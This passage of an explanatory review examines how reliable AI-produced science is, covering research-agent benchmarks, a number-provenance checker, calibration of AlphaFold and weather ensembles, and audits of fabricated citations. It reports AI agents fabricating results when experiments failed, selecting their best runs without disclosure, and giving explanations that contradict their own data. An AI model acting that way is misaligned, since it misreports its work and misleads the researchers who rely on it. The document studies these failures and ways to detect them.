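Fabrication may be more common with other agents and tasks. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of tasks. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found that two earlier systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, fabricated results when experiments went badly.

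### Tracing a number to its source

*Beyond fabrication* also introduces a program that traces numbers automatically. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

1. The program extracts the decimals and percentages from a paper, along with the words around them or the labels of their table row and column.
2. It looks for each value, allowing for rounding, in the result files. It ignores the agent's prose, notes and code, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
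3. It scores each match by how many words the claim shares with the labels of the file entry.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every decoy.

If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ the set of words that label the entry, the score is

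$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

If a claim has ten context words, an entry has six, and they share three, the pair has 13 distinct words and scores $3/\sqrt{13 \times 10} \approx 0.26$.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the program certified the claim. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a model component. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the claim. The human annotators also judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

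Of the 85 claims that the program certified, the annotators judged 78 traceable (92%). In papers set aside for a final test, they judged 27 of 29 traceable. But the program certified only about 23% of the reported results, and most of the uncertified ones were also traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample). Certification is therefore good evidence that a number has the right source, but a lack of certification is only a reason to check the number.

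Searching for a number anywhere in the files is simpler but nearly useless, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A third option is to show a language model the best-matching entries and ask whether they support the claim. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Accepted and traceable | Accepted but unsupported |
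|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Provenance checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude agree | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Claude found almost all the traceable results. But across all 211 labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two methods can be used together, with the checker certifying what it can and Claude suggesting which of the remaining numbers a person should examine first.

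Tracing numbers can't detect every mismatch between a paper and its code. One agent, for example, described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Detecting this requires reading or running the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a system that reads and runs a paper's code and compares what it finds with that paper's claims.

### Whether the AI judge was reliable

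The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and received the highest integrity scores. Lee and colleagues tested its grading by asking the scientists to read three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goals. The scientists also listed 133 major weaknesses. The criteria covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered.

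The comparison supports the finding that the papers fell short scientifically. It is weaker evidence for the integrity grades, which depend on the code and logs as well as the paper. It also gives little indication of how often the judge objects to work that a scientist would accept, because it started from faults that scientists had raised.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions using the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Claude was more lenient on seven of them. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence of a difference is stronger for individual criteria, where the share Claude marked as failed was on average 5.4 percentage points lower per paper, a difference that chance would produce less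 than 2% of the time. Nobody has resolved the disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate.

With only 30 papers, the test can neither establish nor rule out that judges favour agents from their own developer. The failure rate for Anthropic's agents was 16.7% with GPT-6 Astra as judge and 8.1% with Claude. But Claude also failed OpenAI's agents less often than GPT-6 Astra did, at 1.3% compared with 3.5%, a proportionally larger drop. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last.

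The provenance checker allows a comparison that does not depend on any model's opinion. The last column of the table gives the average share of each agent's reported numbers that the checker certified, across the 99 submissions it could process.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 62.8% |
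| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 16.7% |

The checker also puts the two OpenAI agents well ahead, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is unlikely to come only from judging itself, but its certified share is based on just four papers. The judge's and checker's results differ most for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highly with the judge but had few certified numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have checked headline numbers that the agent reported correctly and missed problems elsewhere. The checker may also have performed poorly on sentences with many numbers. Among 14 of Claude Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers checked by hand,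 some were traceable and others appeared in no file.

### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

An agent can mislead readers even if every number in its paper comes from the right run. *Beyond fabrication* describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow. NDTV reports that Shah's team found the same practice in the two systems it tested. The best result would pass a provenance check because the run did take place, so detecting the selection requires a record of the other attempts.

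The explanation of a result can also be wrong. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light as they travel through ice, and the agent had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish the two particles. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which at 10 metres is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

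Muons produce a sharper initial burst of light than electrons, but three of the five agents that received no hints concluded the opposite. They had calculated the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each flash's own duration, which at 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. An electron's flash contains about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals stretch its duration and leave most of the light in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two particles produce similar numbers of photons, both shares were 51%. All these percentages can be traced to real runs, but anyone who relied on the agents' explanation would expect the measure to work at distances where it fails.

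Eulig found that agents reached correct-looking results but gave explanations that conflicted with their own data in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In one of these runs, the agent correctly rejected a false claim that Eulig had planted in the instructions. It then justified its preferred measure by saying that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds. Giving agents a five-step procedure that included challenging their conclusions did not reliably prevent this. The problem appeared in none of the five Claude runs with the procedure, but in both of the Gemini runs with it.

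Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent did not use to support it, and testing it. This exposed four of the seven false explanations. Calculating the one-nanosecond measure exposed the other three, but that works only if somebody already knows a good measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so finding all seven doesn't establish a detection rate. With only one annotator, one simulation and models that are now old, the study shows that the error occurs but not how often.

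*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 203 life-science tasks, some with faults planted in the data or the method. In one task, the data contained broad signals on the genome, but the program's default setting suits narrow ones. The program ran without an error message and produced results that looked complete but underestimated the size of the marked regions.

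Across eight models, agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations on data quality, 34.2% on analysis and 0.6% on proposing hypotheses. The last figure is low partly because the score included novelty as well as accuracy. Agents fully recognised the planted problem in 425 evaluations of analysis tasks, but in 126 of these (29.6%) their conclusions did not fully reflect it.

The agents also often rejected sound datasets, accepting them in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of eight, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five of eight. Even if the agents had rejected every faulty dataset, a rejection would have been only about 1.4 times as likely for a faulty dataset as for a sound one ($64/45$), so an agent's rejection was weak evidence of a fault in this test. However, the sample of sound datasets is small, and the instructions may have encouraged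 suspicion.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in a study published in July 2026, which members of the team describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had six days to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors. The agents also had about $3,000 of credit for using models, according to Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026). These authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

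One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no usable signal of this kind existed. A few failures can't support such a general claim, even if the agent reported each one accurately. Infobae quotes a reviewer who called the conclusion a huge leap.

Many of the problems that the human reviewers found had already appeared in the agents' own AI reviews. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the experiments, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Detecting errors better would therefore not have been enough to fix these papers. The evidence comes from only two projects. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

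## Comparisons with measurement and simulation: confidence in scientific generative models

Models that predict protein structures, the weather or physical parameters usually give an estimate of the error in their predictions. Scientists can test these estimates against crystal structures, weather observations or simulated cases with known answers. Models that generate images often give no such estimate, so viewers may judge the result by how realistic it looks.

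### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the sequence of residues. It also gives each residue a confidence score between 0 and 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test).

The pLDDT is AlphaFold's prediction of how well its structure would match an experimental one around a given residue. The lDDT measures the actual match, using the distances between the residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). It is the average of the shares of these distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the shares are 50%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the residue scores 81. During training, AlphaFold predicted known protein structures, and part of the network learned to predict the resulting scores. A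 pLDDT of 90 therefore means an expected lDDT of 90, not a 90% probability that the residue is in the right place.

pLDDT describes only a residue's immediate surroundings, so two sections of a protein can both score above 90 and still be at the wrong angle to each other. It also doesn't measure what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, the version behind most published predictions, doesn't model the small molecules that bind to a protein (ligands), so a high score doesn't show that the protein will keep the same shape after binding.

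Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions with electron density maps, which show where the electrons are in a protein crystal. They computed the maps using AlphaFold predictions but not the structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold. Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures.

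The table shows how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its position in the deposited structure. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

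Residues predicted with higher confidence clearly had smaller errors, but one in ten of the most confident residues was more than 2 Å out of place. This doesn't necessarily make the pLDDT wrong, because Terwilliger and colleagues aligned whole structures before measuring the errors, so one misplaced section could produce many large errors even if its internal distances were right. The predicted distance was typically off by 0.1 Å for atoms 4 to 8 Å apart and by 0.7 Å for atoms about 50 Å apart. In DeepMind's own earlier tests, the pLDDT was too high about as often as too low, and its correlation with the actual score was 0.76.

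Small errors matter in drug design because a drug has to fit against the protein's side chains (the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain). Among residues predicted with moderate to high confidence, 20% of the side chains differed from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly did not fit the density map. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Predictions were wrong just as often for residues that the original papers had singled out as important as for the rest.

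The proteins in this comparison were unusually easy to predict with confidence. AlphaFold gave 86% of their residues a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% of residues across all human proteins. The lower rows of the table are therefore based on few residues. Every protein in the sample had also formed a crystal, which many proteins don't.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, generates structures by diffusion, which created a new problem. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports that the model's developers found it could generate "hallucinated structures" in intrinsically disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no stable shape, although low confidence can alert users. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) reports that they addressed this by adding structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer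 draws disordered regions as extended loops instead of compact folds, so AlphaFold 3 learned to depict disorder partly from another model's output.

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's pLDDT scores with experimental records of disorder for 72 proteins. They found a mismatch in 32% of residues and classed 22% of residues as hallucinations. The 22% includes disorder predicted in ordered regions as well as order predicted in disordered ones, so it doesn't measure how often the model predicts order where there is none. They attribute the remaining 10% to context. Some disordered regions take on a stable shape when they bind to a partner, so a confident prediction may be right for the bound protein even if it is wrong for the free one.

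The harm an invented fold does depends on how it is used. Öz reports that the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes AI output that researchers go on to test from output that they use as evidence. An invented fold may waste an experiment if researchers test it, but it can support a false conclusion if they use it as evidence.

### Weather forecasts

Small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors in a forecast, so weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or random variations. If 30 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the probability of rain is 60%. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere 12 hours ahead and repeats this step 30 times for a 15-day forecast. Starting from different random noise produces a different forecast in the ensemble.

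According to *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), an ensemble is calibrated when its members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth. Suppose that the truth and $M$ members are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of the members then has a variance of $\sigma^2/M$, and its expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/M)$. Forecasters check this with the spread-skill ratio:

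$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M} \times \frac{\text{average variance of the members}}{\text{average squared error of the ensemble mean}}}.$$

The ratio of an ensemble's spread to the error of its average should be 1. If the members typically differ from their average by 2°C but the average is typically wrong by 3°C, the ratio is about 0.67 and the ensemble is overconfident.

Forecasters can also sort the members and record where the truth falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, all equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated. The truth should then fall outside the ensemble in 2 of 51 cases, or about 4%. If the ensemble is overconfident, the truth falls outside it more often, and the histogram of positions is U-shaped.

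A forecast can pass both tests without being useful. In a stable climate, an ensemble made of the weather on the same date in 50 past years would be calibrated, although it ignores today's conditions. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and $y$ is the actual value. At each $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the temperature will be at most 20°C. The CRPS adds these scores over all values of $z$, so it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones.

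Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GenCast, a generative weather model, on weather up to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Its spread-skill ratio was usually close to 1, meaning that the spread of its ensemble roughly matched its forecast error, and the true value tended to be equally likely to fall at any rank among the ensemble members. GenCast had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. An ensemble made by varying the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI model that gives a single forecast, was consistently overconfident.

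*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the same company's successor to GenCast, now called WeatherNext 2. The model learned by minimising the CRPS directly, and its calibration was generally as good as or better than that of earlier models. However, neither CRPS training nor diffusion guarantees good calibration. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that ECMWF's CRPS-trained AI ensemble had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that a regional diffusion ensemble was overconfident for many variables, while a model trained on the CRPS was much better calibrated.

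### Correcting a forecast as outcomes arrive

An ensemble's average spread can match its average error even if its intervals are too narrow in some places and too wide in others. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, 2026) tested GenCast and two other leading models by counting how often the temperature or rainfall at points around the world fell within the forecast's 90% interval. They found that most of the intervals were too narrow.

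They corrected the intervals by adding a margin $c$ to each end and updating it whenever an outcome arrived. A miss increases $c$ by $0.9\eta$ and a hit reduces it by $0.1\eta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The margin stays level only if there are nine hits for every miss. After $T$ outcomes,

$$\text{miss rate} = 0.1 + \frac{c_{\text{end}} - c_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

As long as $c$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero. In practice, the miss rate came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points in about a month. Unlike the conformal methods for text, this one works even if new cases differ from old ones, because it adjusts as the weather changes. But it needs a steady supply of outcomes, and it guarantees only the long-run miss rate, not the probability of a miss on any one day.

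Asch and colleagues also found that the original intervals did worse on days when temperature or rainfall was in the top 5% for the place and date. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears, because choosing days by their outcome can make any forecast look worse. For example, a calibrated forecast based on past years has a 90% interval that ends at the 95th percentile, so it will miss every day in the top 5%. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an ideal forecast of the average will appear to underestimate record-breaking weather.

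A fairer test compares the number of extremes forecast with the number that occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for record heat over land in 2022. For forecasts made three days ahead, the number of records was about 0.97 times the number WeatherNext 2 predicted, and GenCast was nearly as accurate. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, it was 1.48 times the number predicted. WeatherNext 2 may have had a small advantage because Alet and colleagues had used data from 2022 to guide its development, though not to train the version tested.

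Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022, although the AI advantage on wind faded for more extreme records and longer lead times. But in this test ECMWF's ensemble predicted too many extreme heat records, not too few. The two studies used different reference data, grids and lead times, any of which could explain the difference.

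The reference data are partly produced by a model. ERA5, a widely used record of past weather, combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of models that give single forecasts. Wessel and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using weather station readings, which confirmed their main results.

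### Climate projections

Researchers can check weather forecasts against daily outcomes, but they can't check climate projections this way. The ACE2.5-ERA5 climate model's spread-skill ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day onward in its forecasts for 2020. This is good evidence about the model's short forecasts, but it doesn't show how well the model would respond to decades of rising carbon dioxide.

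Researchers can instead hold back part of the historical record. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests models trained on data from 1850 to 2014 against the warming from 2015 to 2023. It also warns that many AI climate models learn from physics-based simulations that may include future emissions scenarios. If they do, a scenario from the same simulations may not test a model on unfamiliar conditions.

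Another approach is to test a model on a very different climate. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) compared an AI ocean model with a physics-based simulation of conditions 6,000 years ago. The AI model reproduced large-scale patterns but did poorly on interactions deep in the ocean. Further training that improved its standard scores didn't always improve its results on this test. The comparison relies on the physics-based simulation being right.

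*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that a large share of the research on AI climate models includes no evaluation outside the range of the training data.

### Simulation-based inference

Scientists often express a theory as a simulator, a program that takes parameters, such as the transmission rate of a disease, and produces the data that an observer would see. In simulation-based inference, a neural network typically learns from many simulated examples to infer parameters from data. It outputs a posterior, a probability distribution for the parameters given the data.

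Simulation-based calibration tests whether such posteriors have the right width:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, the distribution of values considered plausible before seeing any data.
2. Run the simulator with this value to produce a dataset.
3. Give the dataset to the inference method and draw, say, 99 values from its posterior.
4. Record the rank of the true value among these 99.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

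With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, and each should occur about 1% of the time. Among all the simulations that could have produced a given dataset, the true values follow the correct posterior. If the method's posterior is also correct, the true value is like another draw from it and is equally likely to take any rank. Weather forecasters use the same reasoning when they rank the truth among the members of an ensemble.

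If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls in their tails too often. Suppose the correct posterior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the method gives the right centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 95% intervals will contain the true value only 67% of the time. However, a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass the calibration test.

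In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues compared the leading methods on simulated problems and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. According to *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits this work, they measured how often the posterior's intervals contained the true value. Combining several networks reduced the overconfidence. A given posterior from these methods may not be too narrow, but scientists need to test each application.

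Hermans and colleagues recommend methods that err toward wide intervals, because an interval that is too narrow may lead a scientist to reject the true value, while one that is too wide only leaves more values to consider.

These tests hold for real data only if the simulator resembles nature. Suppose an astronomer's simulator assumes that a telescope detects every photon, but the telescope misses 10%. The network will underestimate a star's brightness by about 10%. If its error margin is 2%, the true value will fall outside that margin. But the ranks will still be uniform, because the simulated data in the test contain the same mistake. More simulations wouldn't reveal it, so the astronomer would need to observe something of known brightness.

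### Images reconstructed from brain activity

Some neuroscientists use brain scans to try to reconstruct what people are seeing. One model converts the recorded brain activity into features of an image, and an image generator turns those features into a realistic picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such methods that had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans.

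One of the original studies generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the picture the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with a negative control. They shuffled the values recorded for each small volume of the brain among the test pictures, which removed any connection between the scans and what the person had seen. Choosing the best of five images still gave convincing reconstructions.

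This was possible partly because the pictures fell into only about 40 groups, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test sets shared many of these groups. If the generator, given shuffled data, picked one of 40 equally common groups at random for each image, at least one of five images would belong to the right group for about 12% of the test pictures. A researcher with hundreds of test pictures could easily fill a figure with such matches. The control therefore shows that convincing examples can appear without information from the brain, but it does not show how often they do.

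Shirakawa and colleagues found further evidence that the methods mostly recognised familiar categories:

- **New pictures.** On a dataset with little overlap between training and test pictures, the methods produced realistic but inaccurate images. They even turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes.
- **New categories.** When the researchers removed a whole group from the training data, the model that translates brain activity often failed to identify that group in every test. Random guessing would have succeeded 2.5% of the time.
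- **Perfect brain data.** When the researchers gave the image generators the correct features, the images had the right subject but didn't closely resemble the originals. Better brain scans alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

iCNN, an older method that doesn't use a text-to-image generator, gave faithful results on both datasets. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Kei Majima, who took part in this study, had helped develop iCNN, so they had an interest in the comparison. The result from shuffled data doesn't depend on how well iCNN performed.

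A common test would not have revealed the failure on new categories. In this test, a reconstruction counts as correct if it is closer to the true picture than to one other picture, and the methods often score above the 50% expected by chance. A method can succeed without recognising the subject. For example, if the true picture shows a skier and the other shows a giraffe, a reconstruction of a snowy mountain would probably be closer to the skier.

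Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a harder test than judging realism, such as using the reconstruction to pick the right picture from 100 candidates. A false reconstruction can look almost as realistic as a genuine one, but would pass this test by chance only 1% of the time. The candidates must include similar pictures, and the comparison must not use the same features that guided the reconstruction. In one analysis they cite, matching by those features picked the right one of two pictures about 75% of the time, while matching by pixels was close to chance.

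### How often the truth arrives, and for which cases

How well researchers can judge whether a model's confidence is justified depends on how many of its predictions they can check and on whether those predictions resemble the ones users will rely on.

| Type of output | When researchers learn the truth | Cases that the tests may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Within days | Conditions more extreme than any on record |
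| Protein structure | When someone determines it by experiment | Disordered regions and untested binding partners |
| Simulation-based inference | Immediately, for simulated data | Real data that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Image from brain activity | Immediately, if the person saw a known picture | Unfamiliar pictures, mental images and dreams |

Brain-imaging researchers know exactly which pictures they showed, but even many known answers don't establish whether their method would work for a dream, which only the dreamer can see.

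Evidence about calibration is strongest for weather forecasting because the outcomes come from the same atmosphere that the next forecast will describe. New protein measurements also arrive regularly, but they favour proteins that are practical to study. Scientists can partly compensate by testing randomly chosen proteins or prioritising unfamiliar ones. Outcomes for climate projections arrive decades later, and future conditions will differ from those in the historical record.

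## Audits: errors found in published papers and deployed research tools

Readers of a published paper seldom have the logs or instrument readings needed to check it, so auditors look for errors they can confirm from the paper and public records. The easiest of these to count are references to works that don't exist.

### How auditors test a reference

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), reports an audit of about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure.

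1. The program takes the identifier attached to a reference and retrieves the matching record from PubMed and Crossref, two large publication databases.
2. It compares the wording of the record with the wording of the reference, and filters out mismatches that are probably harmless.
3. It searches for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If no database has the work, the reference counts as fabricated. If the work exists but has a different identifier, it counts as a reference error.

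Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the analysis team used AI to recognise abbreviated titles, one source of false alarms. The system's precision was 91% in a validation on 500 records. If that holds for the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 references it classed as fabricated are false alarms.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references by title instead of identifier. They matched 95.1% in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. More than five million references remained, and manual checks showed that many were reports, websites or titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model removed the non-academic sources and corrected the titles, which left 1.54% unmatched before a search of Google Scholar removed more. Even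 1.54% is four to seven times the fabrication rate they eventually estimated for three of their four archives, so a failed search is weak evidence that any particular reference is fabricated.

Flagging suspicious references can still leave a lot of manual work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated. The criteria were deliberately strict, so some of the other 434 may be fabricated too.

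Databases can also make a false reference look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it would miss a fabricated title that has spread across papers. It would also accept a real title with invented authors, or a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

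### Why two audits give such different totals

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access part of PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, 2020 to 2025 |
| References tested | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without an identifier |
| What they counted | References found in no database | The rise in unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT |
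| Result | 4,046 in about 38 months | 146,932 in 2025 |

The choice of archives explains only part of the difference. For August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central, 3,353 in arXiv, 767 in SSRN and 478 in bioRxiv. Nearly two thirds of these were in PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also examined, and that one-month figure is twice their total for three years. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

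The restriction to references with a PubMed identifier probably matters most. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can carry a valid identifier only by mistake. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers or the archive often attach identifiers automatically, and that the most obvious fabrications probably lack one. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, so the audit left out about 28.5 million, or 760,000 a month. If only 1.1% of the references left out each month were fabricated, they would account for the 8,140 in August 2025. The validation also measured how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system missed.

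Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high. It is calculated from the difference between two rates, without identifying individual fabricated references, and it assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their earlier level. If authors now cite more works that the databases lack, such as very recent preprints, some of the increase is not due to fabrication. In PubMed Central, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in ordinary mismatches would explain more than a third of the 0.27%. The annual total also assumes that the trend up to August continued until December.

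Topaz and colleagues' total, minus its false alarms, is therefore a minimum. The larger estimate is probably closer to the number of fabricated references in circulation, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to test.

Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references. The widely reported twelvefold rise is from 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51 in the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference grew more slowly, rising sixfold from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the share was 1 in 277.

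Smaller audits found the same trend in other fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. At SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

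### Whether AI caused the errors

The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print. Topaz and colleagues also mention, as possible explanations, changes in which journals the archive covers and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. They found the same two co-authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills may use language models, so the chatbot and paper mill explanations may overlap.

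Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that AI is a major cause. They estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more hallucinated references in subfields and papers where estimated use was higher. The correlation across subfields was 0.44. However, authors in a hurry may both use AI more and check references less, and neither audit observed how authors produced their references.

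We also can't tell from published errors how often models fabricate references in everyday use. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, 20% to 91% of the references that models generated were false. If the true figure is 30%, a 0.27% rate of fabricated references in published papers could mean either that authors took 0.9% of their references from a model and checked none of them, or that they took 9% from a model and caught nine out of ten fabrications.

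### What reviewers and publishers caught

Submissions that arXiv moderators reject contain more hallucinated references than those they accept, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references still get past moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The second figure may overstate how often peer review misses hallucinated references, because some unmatched references are real works that nobody had a reason to remove.

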